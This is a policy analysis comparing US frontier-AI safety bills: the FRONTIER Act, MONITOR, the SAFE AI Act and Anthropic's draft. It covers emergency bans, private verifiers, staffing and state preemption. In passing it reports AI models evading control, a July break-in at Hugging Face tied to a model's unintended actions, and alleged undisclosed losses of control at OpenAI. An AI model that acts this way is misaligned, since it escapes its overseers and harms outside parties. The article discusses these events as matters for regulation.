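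"Imminent catastrophic risk" is the more dangerous phrase, because it can trigger a ban. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now but allow the disaster to be years away. The bill also sets no minimum probability. A Secretary who wanted to suspend a model with strong hacking skills could probably find an argument for doing so.

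Officials could also add paperwork by updating the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, asking for more information in several reports, and ordering an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change in risk. The office could become stricter with the companies it already covers, as the NRC did, but it would have trouble moving into new subjects because every important duty concerns catastrophic risk. These powers would not let it inspect school lessons, for example.

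### An office created in one line

Supporters of a strong regulator have the opposite complaint, that the new office would be too weak. The July bill creates the office inside a definition, which says only that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill appropriates no money and grants no special power to hire experts. The only fee it allows would cover the cost of registering large developers. The June draft authorized $100 million a year, nearly seven times CAISI's budget, although Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

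Besides writing the three sets of rules, the office would license and oversee IVOs, read every incident report from developers, and send Congress an annual summary. Commerce could lend it staff, but CAISI already has too few people for its own work.

Understaffing at the office in the July bill would hurt companies less than at the FAA's space office, because the bill doesn't require models to be approved. It would usually lead to poor oversight instead. For example, the duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the office licensed the first one with room for a client, so it would never begin if the office licensed none.

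The two criticisms are compatible. The Secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, long before the office had experts who could judge whether an order was necessary. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. An office with no money might therefore be worse for developers than a well-funded one, because the Secretary would be exercising broad discretion with little technical help.

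### Would private verifiers reduce bureaucracy?

An IVO would apply to the office for a licence, with a plan explaining how it would test a developer's safety measures. Officials would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough. A very large developer would then hire an IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

The IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those fixes were enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but it couldn't itself block the model.

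Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition could help, since an IVO could adopt a better test without waiting for a new regulation and could pay experts more than a government office could. The bill also requires each IVO to explain how it will keep its methods up to date.

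IVOs would have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses the IVO and would normally pay it. The July bill bans payments that depend on the result of the separate annual audit, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the new office. If five developers needed an IVO and three IVOs shared the work, each would have only one or two clients, and losing a client could put an IVO out of business.

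The bill partly offsets this pressure. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But no rule takes away a licence for demanding too much of developers. An IVO would have the same reason to be cautious as an FDA official, but also a reason to please its client, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

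People harmed by a careless assessment would have little recourse. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. This would make it easier to start an IVO, but it would also remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

IVOs would mostly move bureaucracy out of the government instead of reducing it. Suppose a very large developer releases six new frontier models in a year. California's law requires it to write 11 regular documents. Under the July bill, it would write at least 16: a framework, six model reports, four summaries of internal risk, a registration statement, and four documents responding to its IVO's two reports. Its auditor and IVO would write at least five more. Little of this work would appear in the federal budget.

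Government testing might even be simpler. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a different plan for private assessors, suggested that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. One public team could also compare all the developers directly. IVOs make more sense if the number of covered companies grows, or if the government can't hire enough experts.

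Anthropic's draft would require less of the evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that they wouldn't need a licence. That means less paperwork but less protection against evaluators who tell clients what they want to hear.

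### Which limits survive in the revision

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the basic structure of a Commerce regulator, private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The largest known change is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Their comparison omits the July bill's most important restraints on officials: the thresholds that can only be raised, the 45- and 90-day limits, and the ban on using other laws to suspend a model. These matter more to the case against a new agency than the absence of safety standards. If the revised bill dropped the ban, for example, developers would face both the new emergency power and the old export controls.

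Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier version, hasn't formally joined the new bill, but Trahan says she is still talking to him.

### Approval before release

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a full licensing system. IVOs would help assess advanced models, and the government would have to approve each one before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

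A formal system could give developers the published rules, reasons and appeals that the informal one lacks. But MONITOR would also delay every advanced model, when only a few have been delayed so far. Developers would have to wait even if nobody had found anything wrong, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would let them proceed unless the Secretary found an emergency.

The burden of a licensing system depends mostly on its deadlines and on what happens when officials miss them. A licensing law would be much less burdensome if it copied the FDA's rule for human trials, which lets a company go ahead unless officials object by a set deadline.

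Licensing releases also does little about accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, where they might notice such accidents as they happen.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

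Resident evaluators could see problems that a company might leave out of a report. An evaluator stationed at OpenAI could have asked at the time about the losses of control that California alleges the company did not disclose publicly.

Staffing would be difficult. At the rate California estimated for its own AI staff, ten evaluators at each of seven developers would cost about $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget. Evaluators who hoped for a job at the company they were checking might hesitate to upset it.

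Beyond testing, the draft would let CAISI make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use to build them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

This is the widest power in any of the proposals. Supporters would say it addresses the right problem, since the AI Futures Project found that slowing the use of AI in AI research gains much more time than delaying a single training run. But it would let officials restrain an entire company's progress before finding any particular model dangerous. There is no agreed measure of how fast capabilities grow, so the limits would depend heavily on judgment. They would also apply to American developers but not Chinese ones.

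The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule after the July break-in. Liability requires no new officials, so a libertarian who rejects the rest of the draft might accept this part.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, assessments would also start about 18 months after the bill became law if the office took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed an IVO the next day.

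Some delay is reasonable. The EU had to postpone its rules on high-risk AI when the standards weren't ready. But SAFE's timetable is flawed because the emergency power would start almost immediately, long before the arrival of the evaluators who could advise on its use. Congress could fund CAISI's hiring at once and postpone the new duties until the evaluators were in place.

### What would happen to state laws

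The argument over preemption changed more than any other between June and December. The June draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave several recent state laws in place, including Illinois's new transparency law for large models. DLA Piper, however, thought the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing because the draft would bar states from enforcing existing laws.

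Because of this provision, the draft lost support from people who liked the rest of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but told ArcaMax that this focus didn't justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

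Obernolte and Trahan then limited preemption to the subjects their federal rules covered, namely disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws, so it could have gone ahead. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill after this change, according to Trahan's office.

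However, the narrower version had no three-year limit, and it risked a gap in oversight. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets, and the text would have overridden them as soon as it became law. But developers would have had up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the office 180 days to set up incident reporting. Congress could close that gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement starts.

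None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. This protects the public if the federal agency proves weak, but it also means the industry wouldn't get the main benefit a federal agency could offer, a single set of rules. A developer might have to satisfy a federal office, New York's new office and any state that later passed stricter laws, although California and New York could accept federal incident reports instead of their own.

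Some in Congress still want to give the AI industry relief from state laws if it accepts stronger federal rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block models, and overridden state AI laws.

### Sponsors, developers and libertarians

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act present it as a set of minimum protections. Sara Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that no industry gets to police itself and that people's safety shouldn't depend on a company's promise. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, emphasizes clear rules, an outside check on developers' work and room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards. Her reasons suggest that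 some conservatives will accept a stronger federal role if states keep theirs.

Anthropic also wants a law, but its draft is much milder than the one its chief executive describes in his essays. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm above the July bill's thresholds, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The Next Web reports that officials would have to prove the danger in court.

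Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that requiring a court hearing before a ban could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft is partly intended to make stopping a model harder, since the government can now do so with a letter. The hearing would give developers far more protection than the July FRONTIER Act does. But the draft would need a very fast emergency procedure, because a model could do serious damage before the court ruled.

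Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflects proposals it had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny.

After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Democrats in Congress offered other plans in early October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, an approach that would rely on courts instead of an agency.

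The Cato Institute fears that officials would use an "FDA for AI" against disfavored companies. This concern applies to any of these plans that lets officials decide which models people may use. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by requiring officials to give written reasons and publish final orders, and by limiting the kinds of harm that count. But the Act gives the decision to a member of the President's cabinet, the arrangement Cato has most reason to distrust.

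The July bill would also have met part of the September coalition's demand for openness by requiring its office to publish proposed rules and take public comments.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire. Democrats will control the next one, which improves the chances of the stricter proposals, but President Trump could veto them. His March plan for federal legislation ruled out new regulatory bodies. A bill that he would sign, or that could attract enough Republicans to override a veto, would probably need to draw more on the July bill's limits than on MONITOR's licensing.
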